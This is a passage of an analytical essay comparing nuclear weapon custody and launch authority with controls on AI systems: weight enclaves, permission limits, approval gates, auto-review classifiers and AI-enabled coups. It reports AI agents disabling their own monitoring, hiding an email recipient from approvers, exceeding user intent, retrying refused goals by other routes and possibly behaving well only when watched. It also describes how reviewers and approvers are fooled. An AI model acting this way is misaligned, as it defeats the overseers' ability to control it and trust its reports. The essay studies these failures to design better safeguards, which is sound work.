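The military argued that divided control invites confusion, and that crews who had never handled a weapon could not rely on it. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Truman sided with the civilians in 1948, then gave ground in steps:

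- In the summer of 1950 he let the military store casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The cores stayed in the United States, to follow by fast aircraft.
- In April 1951 he approved sending a few complete weapons to Guam, without consulting the commission first.
- In September 1952 he agreed that the military should have custody of all weapons kept abroad, and of as many at home as it needed for readiness.

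The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted complete weapons near the front because broken communications, transport problems or enemy action could delay the arrival of the cores. Truman replied in 1952 that the existing deployments should be enough if the armed services had not overstated how quickly they could fly the parts out.

President Eisenhower was less resistant to military custody. In June 1953 he let the military deploy cores to match the casings it already had at sea and in places where the United States could decide alone. Wellerstein writes that civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office. By the time he left in 1961, the military controlled 90% of about 18,000.

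No single decision ended civilian custody. Wellerstein attributes the change to a more dangerous Soviet Union, a commission that fought less hard for its role, and new weapon designs. Some bombs of the early 1950s let the crew insert the core during the flight, which suited separate storage, but later designs sealed the core inside. He adds that engineers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had still been the government's top priority, so the sealed designs were partly a result of the shift away from civilian custody.

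A limited form of separation continued within the United States. National Guard units, which answered to the states, ran more than half of the active air defense sites in the continental United States. As late as 1969 they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. Withholding the plug was enough to keep the warhead under federal control, and fitting it took far less time than flying a core across an ocean and installing it.

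### Two halves in a South African vault

South Africa built a handful of nuclear weapons in the 1980s and then dismantled them. They were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. South Africa kept the front and back halves of each bomb, both of which contained uranium, in separate small vaults inside a larger one.

The Institute for Science and International Security, citing an official at the state arms company, reports that a weapon's front and back halves could leave storage at the same time only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered a section of a code that nobody held in full. Staff never worked on a front and a back together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* also lists four approvals, one of them with a code held by the president, but describes the separated parts as the nuclear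 and the delivery components. The two descriptions could refer to different stages of assembly. Neither source gives the time needed to join the parts.

The delay can't have mattered much to South Africa, because its plan didn't require a launch within minutes. It intended to hint at its weapons, then reveal them privately to Western governments, and finally announce or test one, hoping the West would step in. The choice is much harder for a state that means to deter a surprise attack.

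The rules also depended on people following them. SIPRI's *The Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) describes an experiment in 1979, before the arms company took over. Scientists laid both halves of the first device on a table in an ordinary building far from any high-security vault. An operator pushed one half toward the other with a metrestick to see how close the uranium came to a chain reaction, while a block kept them a safe distance apart. During the experiment, the halves were together without any of the approvals that were later required.

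### China, India and Pakistan

None of these three states publishes its storage procedures, so descriptions of them are outside estimates. Analysts believe China keeps most of its warheads in a central mountain depot, under a unit separate from the brigades that operate the missiles, and would send them out by road and rail in a crisis. In India, civilian atomic scientists traditionally held the cores, the defense research agency held the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Analysts have generally assumed that joining the parts would take hours or days, but there is no official figure for either country.

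One military organization, the Strategic Plans Division, oversees Pakistan's whole arsenal, so any separation is between places and teams, and no civilian agency holds any of the components. In 2001 the Pentagon judged that Pakistan probably stored its weapons as components and could assemble them fairly quickly.

Separation gives an enemy more ways to disable a weapon. To use invented numbers, suppose the warhead depot has a 50% chance of remaining usable after an attack, the missile base 50% and the road between them 80%. The owner then has only a 20% chance of being able to fire, compared with 50% if the warheads were already on the missiles. Spreading the parts over several sites would improve these odds, but each site would need its own guards and custodians.

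Submarines make separation nearly impossible, because a boat on patrol can't return to port for its warheads without giving up the concealment that protects it. India announced its first such patrol in 2018. Sealed canisters have a similar effect for missiles on land. The canister protects the missile and lets a crew launch it quickly. Opening it to fit a warhead would lose much of that advantage, so the warhead tends to be fitted before the canister is sealed.

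The Stockholm institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that China had about 600 warheads, perhaps 24 of them deployed with their launchers. It counted all of India's roughly 180 warheads and Pakistan's roughly 170 as stored, but thought that India's new canister missiles might carry warheads in peacetime once they entered service. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. A missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it, and satellites can't easily show whether it does. Even so, the trend in China and India is away from storing warheads separately from their missiles.

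### De-alerting

Some American reformers want to move partway toward separate storage by de-alerting weapons that are now ready to fire. De-alerting means making a weapon slower to use, for instance by switching off part of the missile or removing its warhead. William Perry, the former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, a policy analyst, would take land-based missiles off alert and give up the option of launching them on warning of an attack. They argue that deterrence doesn't require an immediate response, and that giving the president more time to decide makes a false alarm less likely to start a war.

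Even a little extra time could help officials catch many more false warnings. If they took ten minutes on average to recognize one, and the times followed an exponential distribution, 37% of false warnings would still look real after ten minutes, but only about 1 in 400 would after an hour. Actual times may not follow this distribution, but a president who can decide after the missiles are due to land can also wait to see whether any arrive.

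Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, gave Knight-Boyle two objections. One is that the Minuteman guidance system was designed to stay on all the time, and it fairly often fails to restart properly after crews switch it off for maintenance. Nobody knows how much of a switched-off force would come back, or how soon. This is a reason not to switch missiles off, but perhaps less of a reason to reject other ways of delaying a launch.

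His other objection is that if the United States and Russia both de-alerted their missiles, they would race to re-alert them in a crisis. If each side needed 24 hours and one started three hours earlier, its missiles would be ready three hours before its opponent's, which might tempt it to strike in that time. Letting each side see the other's preparations wouldn't prevent the race, and might start it.

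The objection is serious, but its force depends on what other nuclear forces each side has. American submarines at sea could retaliate even if every land-based missile were off alert, so an enemy would gain little from a three-hour lead. Weaver himself notes that in a crisis the United States would send out more submarines and put bombers on alert, so the president would depend less on launching the land-based missiles early. A country whose whole arsenal sits in a few depots has more reason to fear losing the race.

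### The parts of an AI system

An AI system also has parts that different people could hold. The joining times below are rough estimates for a modern data center.

| Part | What the system can't do without it | Time to join |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run at all | Minutes over a fast network, hours or days if someone carries them |
| Large-scale computing power | Train a large model or run many copies | Minutes, if the machines are free |
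| Network access | Reach anything outside its own machines | Seconds, or longer if someone has to install a cable |
| Tool permissions | Take particular actions, such as editing a file | Seconds |
| Credentials | Use services that demand a password or key | Less than a second |

Most of these separations are closer to the Nike Hercules plug than to a nuclear core stored on another continent, because an administrator can undo several of them from one keyboard.

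The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would make the weights of the most sensitive models much slower to move. It would keep them in enclaves, which are small isolated areas of a network that has no outside connection. Only signed and tested code could run in an enclave, and most research experiments would run elsewhere. A physical limit would restrict how fast data could leave, and anyone who wanted to move data faster would have to carry it out on encrypted drives.

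The bandwidth cap restores delay. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the cap is a million bits per second, copying the weights out would take about three months, compared with 13 minutes on an ordinary 10-gigabit link. The capped link could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a great deal of useful work. The drives restore some visibility because a person has to carry them out.

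Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap might rule out training one model across several sites. They also list a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a rival can use them to train an imitation, but the cap still lets out 20,000 words a second, which is a lot of training material.

### Removing two permissions out of ten

Tool permissions are easier to separate than weights because an owner can withhold some and leave the rest. Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving a program or person only the access a task requires. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to find out which permissions an AI system can do without. The user tests the system on questions that resemble its real work, looks at the wrong answers, and works out which permissions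 the system would need to act on them. Any permission it would need to act on a wrong answer but not on the right one is a candidate for removal.

In one example, an AI assistant handles classified records at an American intelligence agency. Someone has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks the assistant for a summary.

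The assistant should suggest markings for the unmarked lines, ask a human to confirm them, and leave those lines out of the summary until then. Marking them all top secret would probably hide harmless information. Marking them all unclassified, or summarizing them without markings, might leak top secret material to the analyst.

Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might have. Two of them, writing its markings into the notes and drawing on unmarked lines in a summary, aren't needed for the right answer. Without them, the assistant can still do its job but can't carry out any of the three wrong answers.

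The example is hypothetical and assumes that something enforces the limits. The second limit is hard to enforce because the assistant has to read the unmarked lines to suggest markings for them. If the same model then writes the summary, only an instruction keeps it from using those lines. It would be safer to have one system read everything and never answer analysts, while a separate system answers them using only the lines they may see. This would be closer to the way South Africa stored its weapons in two halves.

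The method can also miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent allowed to both read private files and send email can leak the files. Pistillo and colleagues concede that their approach has the known faults of such tests, including incomplete coverage and models that can detect when they are being tested.

### When joining takes seconds

Separate storage delayed nuclear use because moving warheads by truck or aircraft took time. An AI developer has to create the delay deliberately, for example with a rule that any new permission takes effect 24 hours after someone requests it. An administrator who can grant the permission can often cancel the wait too, so someone else should control the timer. A fixed wait would be harmful in an emergency, so the person controlling the timer would also need standing instructions like those for the hospital agent.

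Visibility is harder to recreate for AI systems. A convoy leaving a warhead depot stands out because convoys are rare, but a large company may change thousands of permissions a day, and a dangerous change looks much like the others in a log. Monitoring works better if the company picks out a few combinations that almost never need to occur, such as sensitive model weights on a machine with internet access, and alerts someone outside the team whenever one does.

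Rival developers who agreed to keep their model weights off their largest clusters would face a worse version of Weaver's race, because either could load its weights onto a cluster within minutes and the other probably wouldn't notice.

Joining the parts is also harder to undo for model weights than for warheads or credentials. Custodians can return a warhead to its store, which leaves the missile as harmless as before. An owner can cancel an agent's credential, although this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. But moving weights back into their enclave does nothing about any copy someone made while they were on a connected machine. Slow, physical separation is therefore most valuable for the weights, while credentials can be issued quickly as long as they can be canceled just as quickly.

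## Approving individual AI actions

An administrator can issue an agent's credentials in under a second, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do with them. This problem was simpler for nuclear planners, who had to control one unmistakable kind of event. An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and the same action can be trivial or disastrous. Deleting a folder might clear away old test results or destroy the only copy of a year's work.

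If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them need human approval, someone has to review 100 requests. At two minutes each, that takes 200 minutes, or almost half of one person's working day.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may work freely. The other 720 needed approval, which would have taken one person 24 hours at two minutes each. OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead, and it approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

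### Sorting actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software gate that blocks any action matching a "deny" rule, runs any action matching an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions similarly, but uses a separate AI model, called a classifier, in place of the person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, where version control keeps the old copies. The classifier checks everything else. Its default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, switching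 off logs and altering shared systems.

Sorting commands by their text works badly. A user who allows every command beginning with "python" has allowed any program written in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users have rules about this broad. A command's effect can also depend on its destination, since uploading code to a team's private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one is a leak.

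### A permit for one exact action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a Chinese security company, propose a stricter procedure for the actions a gate does hold in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026). Their "execution grant" is a permit that covers one exact action, works once and expires. Their example is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

1. Someone with authority sets the limits of the task. The agent may send up to 10,000 USDC from one account to Alice within a window of 1,000 seconds.
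2. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice, with a maximum fee. It may not leave any detail to fill in later.
3. A checker compares the proposal with two sets of rules. The permanent rules cap transfers at 10,000. Day-to-day rules can tighten that cap, here to 9,000, but can never loosen it. The checker also needs evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved this transfer.
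4. If everything is in order, software records the decision together with a digital fingerprint of the transfer. This record gives nobody the power to pay.
5. A separate component issues the grant.
6. When someone presents the grant, the payment system repeats the checks, makes the payment and cancels the grant in one indivisible step.

If the system paid first and canceled the grant afterwards, two requests arriving together might both go through. If the agent changes the recipient to Bob, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails. The system also refuses the payment if evidence is missing, expired or conflicting.

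Wu and colleagues built and tested a small version. It gave the right answer in 34 cases, including malformed and forbidden transfers, and passed 15 checks for problems such as expiry, cancellation and tampering. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to cancel it, and these also ended correctly.

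These tests show that software can carry out the rules, at least for a simulated payment in one computer's memory, but not that the software would withstand an attacker. Wu and colleagues wrote both the checker and the program that verified its answers, and the two share some code.

The rules might be awkward on a busy account. In the example, the grant depends on the exact state of the account's ledger, so any other payment would void it. Software could rerun the checks within moments, and the human approval could probably stand because it applies to the transfer, not the balance.

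A more serious limitation is that the grant matters only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that finds an administrator's password can bypass the procedure. The checker also cannot verify that the person who set the task chose the right Alice.

### What the approver sees

Wu and colleagues treat human approval as evidence but do not examine how the approver reached the decision. An approver can be deceived, as the Bybit signers were when thieves showed them a false transaction.

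Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose an alternative that focuses on the display. A gateway on a separate machine receives the agent's proposed action and describes it without relying on the agent's account. The approver reads this description on a phone, which signs a fingerprint of the action. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the action, so the agent cannot substitute a different one after approval. The idea comes partly from European payment rules, under which an approval code is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

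In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a hidden copy to another address and left this out of its description. All 15 AI models acting as approvers approved the request when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the gateway's, which listed both recipients. Across all the tests, the gateway's descriptions raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

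No people took part, so the figures may not hold for human approvers. A second device made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own machine. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from denying the agent control over the description, although a separate phone should help if an attacker controls that machine.

Many existing products lack even the basic protection of preventing an action from changing after someone has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues could check for this protection in eight systems for running agents, and four lacked it.

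### Nuclear counterparts

| Step for an AI action | Nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the action needs approval | None, because all nuclear use needs it | An AI gate can fail by sorting an action wrongly |
| Describe the action in fixed terms | A preplanned strike option | Planners write the options in advance, while an agent writes its proposal just before acting |
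| Tie the approval to that description | An authentication tag that depends on the order | No public account establishes that launch orders have such a tag |
| Let the approval work once, for a limited time | Codes that change | A nuclear code covers a period, while a grant covers one action |
| Issue the grant separately | The enabling code for a PAL | A grant unlocks one action, while a weapon stays unlocked until someone relocks it |

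Preplanning is the hardest part to copy. Lawyers and officers can study a strike option for months, but a person approving an AI agent's proposal may have two minutes. A company could prepare templates for common requests, such as paying an approved supplier up to a set amount, and have experts review each template once. People would then need to examine only the requests that fit no template.

### How people answer agents' requests

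Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

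Anthropic used this result to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, depending on how the permission system worked. That is better than Anthropic's 86%, but still poor. In a randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those using ordinary human approval.

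At Anthropic's rate, human review catches very little for the time it takes. If 1 in 1,000 gated actions is dangerous, the company with 100 requests a day would see a dangerous one every ten days and catch one about every 74 days, after roughly 245 hours of reviewing.

People also stop reviewing altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes Anthropic research in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

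*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

### AI models as approvers

An AI reviewer doesn't tire, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

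Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway its decision. The two models can still fail together if they share weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers have misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Whether a classifier should approve actions depends on how carefully a person would review them. Replacing a tired user with a classifier that catches most dangerous commands is an improvement. For important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

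### Actions worth a person's attention

Because attention is limited, a company should reserve it for actions that are irreversible, large or hard to detect. Anthropic uses a severity scale that combines scope with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

A rule that required approval for every irreversible action would cover too many actions, because nobody can unsend an email and agents may send hundreds. A better rule might require approval only for irreversible actions that are also large or hard to detect. Engineers can also make some actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding outgoing email for ten minutes. These actions may then no longer need approval.

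Changes to monitoring should require approval even when they are small and easy to undo, because they can hide what happens afterward. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission they did not have (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Another way to save attention is to ask people to approve larger units of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a plan rather than on each step. Similarly, a president can choose a strike option without approving each target. But a plan leaves out details, so software would have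 to check each action against it and send any that depart from it back to a person.

Licensing a whole deployment is coarser still. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an AI system receive a signed certificate for a particular use in a particular country if it meets the required score on each of five measures, including control and auditability. The certificate would expire, and the issuer could revoke it earlier. A certificate could settle whether a hospital may use an agent, but not whether the agent should delete a particular record.

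### When nobody answers

Wu and colleagues block any action that is missing an approval. This is the right default for a large payment or a deletion, since the work can usually wait until morning. As with unlock codes, the choice depends on whether wrongly blocking an action or wrongly allowing it would do more harm. For the agent guarding a hospital's network, blocking everything would do more harm, so it has standing permission to take a few reversible steps.

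Stopping can also do damage. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode hands the decision to the user. If the agent has no way to ask the user, the software ends the process. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave records split between two systems. It should get approval for the whole operation, including a way to reverse it, before it starts.

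After a refusal, an agent may try another route to the same goal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Sometimes the user wants the agent to try another route. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, an agent that has been denied must find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask. But if the user objected to the goal itself, the agent shouldn't pursue it even by a safer path.

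An approval should cover only the exact action requested, while a refusal should also cover close variants. Under exact matching, a transfer of 7,499 USDC is a different action from one of 7,500. This prevents an agent from using an approval for a different transfer, but if refusals were matched the same way, the agent could resubmit a refused transfer with a trivial change. If an approver has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each bad request, an agent that submits 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting one through, compared with 14% if the gate locks after three attempts.

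Weapon designers limited the number of wrong codes that could be entered for the same reason. Kodathala and colleagues include such limits in their gateway, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

### Harm built from harmless steps

A gate that judges each action separately can miss a harmful result that an agent reaches through steps that are each acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem with a long-running model used inside the company. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

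The best reply to the objection is therefore to judge each action in light of the ones before it. For anything measurable, this can be done with a running total and no AI monitor. If payments under $1,000 need no approval, an agent could send ten payments of $900, but a daily limit of $2,000 on unapproved payments would stop the third.

A nuclear weapon doesn't need this kind of memory because the last step has to pass through the arming circuit, where the PAL can block it however innocent the earlier steps looked. Payments can be blocked at the bank in the same way, and a company can create a similar checkpoint for its data by sending all outgoing traffic through a single gateway. Some harms have no such checkpoint. For example, an agent could mislead a manager over several weeks through messages that each contain a small distortion, with no single message that obviously should be stopped.

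A monitor that tracks only one session would also miss steps spread across several agents. Running totals should therefore cover the whole account, so that ten agents sending one payment each reach the same limit as one agent sending ten.

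## Crews who can refuse, and AI systems that carry out orders

Someone approving an AI agent's payment can look at earlier payments, while a missile crew can check that a launch order is genuine but has almost nothing else to judge it by. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said on Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that training conditioned crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

Crews that did have doubts would struggle to stop a launch, because votes from two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles. Suppose each of the ten officers independently refuses a suspicious order with the same probability, and either officer in a crew can block its vote. Each officer would then have to refuse about 44% of the time for an even chance of stopping the launch. Officers who can't tell lawful orders from unlawful ones would refuse valid orders at the same rate, so half of all valid launch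 orders would fail too.

People nearer the top of the chain can do more to slow or prevent a strike. Feaver told the Senate, in testimony that Knight-Boyle quotes, that a president would need many people to cooperate in a strike, and that their questions would slow it down. A president who expects awkward questions may also decide not to give the order. Authentication doesn't provide this delay or deterrent.

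### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training in California to become a Minuteman launch officer. He told Radiolab that the checks on crews satisfied him completely. But when the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, he noticed that nobody had described any check on the president. After the lesson, he asked the instructor about this, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

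According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), Hering asked how a crew member could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgment.

The Air Force removed Hering from training, about six days before graduation by his recollection. His superiors said he had no need to know the answer. He recalls a military judge offering to tear up the question so that everyone could forget it, but he still wanted a reply. He then asked for a different job, but the Air Force withheld his promotion, took away his security clearance and, after his appeals failed, made him retire. He became a truck driver and later a counselor.

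General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, disputed this account. He wrote that Hering had said several times that he would turn his key, but each time only if a condition was met, such as his thinking that the order was legal or the launch morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. If Dougherty was right, Hering was claiming a personal veto over launch orders, but Hering said he only wanted to be told that someone above him had that power.

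Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that Hering's question alarmed the military because deterrence works only if an enemy believes that crews will carry out an order to retaliate. This is a good reason not to let every crew judge its orders, but a weaker reason for refusing to answer Hering, because a check on first strikes at the top of the chain of command would not have affected retaliation. The military may have refused because the truthful answer was that nobody had the authority to veto the president.

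Giving crews more discretion would also mean trusting them more. Blair told Slate that he had once worked out how to launch missiles without authorization. The article puts the number of missiles at 200 in one place and 150 in another.

### A doubted order on Okinawa

In one disputed account of a 1962 incident, a crew did have enough context to doubt an authenticated order. The account comes from John Bordne, then an American airman on the Japanese island of Okinawa. He told it to a Kyodo News journalist, Ota (2015), who reported it in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, and to a disarmament campaigner, Tovish (2015), who reported it in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

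Bordne says that early on October 28, during the Cuban missile crisis, a routine radio broadcast to the eight launch crews on Okinawa ended with an order to launch. Each crew had four Mace B cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. All three parts of the order's code matched.

Bordne's captain, William Bassett, was suspicious. American forces were at alert level DEFCON 2, and a launch order was supposed to come only at DEFCON 1. Three of the crew's four targets were outside the Soviet Union, which seemed odd in a crisis with Moscow. The crew also thought they should already have felt explosions if a surprise attack had forced commanders to skip the move to DEFCON 1.

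Bassett asked the operations center to repeat the broadcast, pretending it had been unclear, and the same order came back. Another launch officer, a lieutenant whose targets were all in the Soviet Union, decided to launch. Bassett had two armed airmen sent to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to do so without confirmation. Bassett telephoned the major who had sent the order and demanded that he either raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or cancel the launch. The major told the crews to stand down.

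Ota reports that a second veteran confirmed Bordne's account but would not be named. Tovish found Bordne truthful on everything Tovish could check, but acknowledged that nobody had definitively confirmed the story. Bordne heard only Bassett's side of the telephone calls, and Bassett died in 2011.

Blair considered the account plausible because he knew of similar mistakes. During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of a training one. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command sent out an exercise launch order as a real one. In both cases authentication worked and the message failed the crews' checks, but on Okinawa the codes supposedly matched.

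*Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), an analysis dating from 2016, rejects most of the story. Mindling maintained Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of them. He found no record that Pacific forces ever went to DEFCON 2, and no veteran who could corroborate Bordne's account, even at a reunion attended by members of the Okinawa missile group. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966, told him that crews there received no codes in the middle of a shift, had no launch keys and did not know their targets. If that was also true in 1962, Bassett could not have read out a target list. A group of veterans from Bordne's squadron also told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that his claims were false (Tritten, 2015).

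Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, so the procedures might have changed. Mindling concedes that something unusual may have happened that night. But Bordne says the major was court-martialed, which should have left records, and nobody has produced any. The story remains unproven, and several of its details are probably wrong.

Even if the account is true, it is only partly reassuring. The lieutenant received the same order and was ready to obey it, perhaps because his target list gave him less reason to doubt it. If the order had been real, Bassett would have been threatening to kill an officer for doing his duty.

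### When nobody else has to agree

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a leader seize power without other people's cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, but AI systems that obeyed one leader could replace them. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

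Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. A coup might not need many of these robots. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. Suppose instead that the plot uses 100 copies of one AI model, and the model has a 5% chance of being the kind that would expose a plot. The copies would probably all behave alike, so the plot would stay secret about 95% of the time. The real figures are unknown, and people who plot together influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent. But replacing many people with copies of one model turns many separate decisions into something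 close to one.

Better authentication would not help here, and could make matters worse. The orders are genuine if the plotter is the head of state, and they look genuine if the plotter has stolen the release authority's keys. In both cases, a system that obeys only correctly signed orders would ignore a general who told it to stop.

Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users but works for someone else. A company's chief executive might have AI systems build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to later ones. Signatures would not prevent this, because the model would be following instructions that never went through a gate.

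The need for human cooperation is a flawed safeguard. Soldiers have carried out many coups, and plenty of people have obeyed criminal orders. The worry is that replacing people with AI systems would remove even the chance that someone would refuse.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One answer is to give AI systems something like a soldier's duty to disobey unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal as giving these agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

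The case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government gives agents such power, it should verify that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to". Davidson and colleagues likewise want developers to include a rule on following the law in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

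Law has an advantage over a model's own ethical views as a standard for refusing orders, because legislatures and courts make it in public and citizens can change it. It would also rule out many of the steps in a coup, such as hacking the army's drones or arresting judges without cause.

Like missile crews, an AI system may lack the facts it needs to apply the law. Suppose a president orders AI-controlled troops to surround the legislature. The purpose could be to protect legislators from a bomb threat or to stop them from voting, and the order could have the same wording and valid signature in both cases. To tell the difference, the system would need information from someone other than the president, such as a request for help from the legislature's security staff.

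The law can also be unclear, or controlled by the leader giving the orders. Scholars disagree about whether a president may order a nuclear first strike without approval from Congress, so an AI system told to follow the law would have to take a side or refer the question to someone else. A leader who already controls the courts could get them to approve an emergency decree and then give orders that are formally lawful.

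Hernandez Delgado raises the more technical question of whether developers can make a model's obedience to the law last. A model might follow the law while evaluators are watching and break it once oversight weakens. A missile crew's superiors face a similar problem, since a drill can't show what an officer would do in a real war. But copies of a model all come from the same training run, so they could all fail in the same way, which is less likely among officers.

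### AI that defers to people

The opposite approach is to build AI that carries out instructions and accepts correction, and to leave every veto with people. The main argument for it is that nobody can yet verify an AI system's judgment well enough to let it overrule a government. Mistaken goals could lead a system to classify an attempt to switch it off as illegitimate.

This works only if several people hold vetoes. A model that defers to a single person would suit someone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. The two-person rule and threshold signatures could help enforce the first recommendation by requiring officials from different institutions to approve any large deployment of armed robots. Each official would also need an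 independent source of information, or the same false information could deceive them all, as it did the Bybit signers.

A leader could try to weaken these arrangements before attempting a coup, for instance by replacing the other officials with loyalists. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they argue that some are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that leaders may only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity.

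### What can go wrong with refusal

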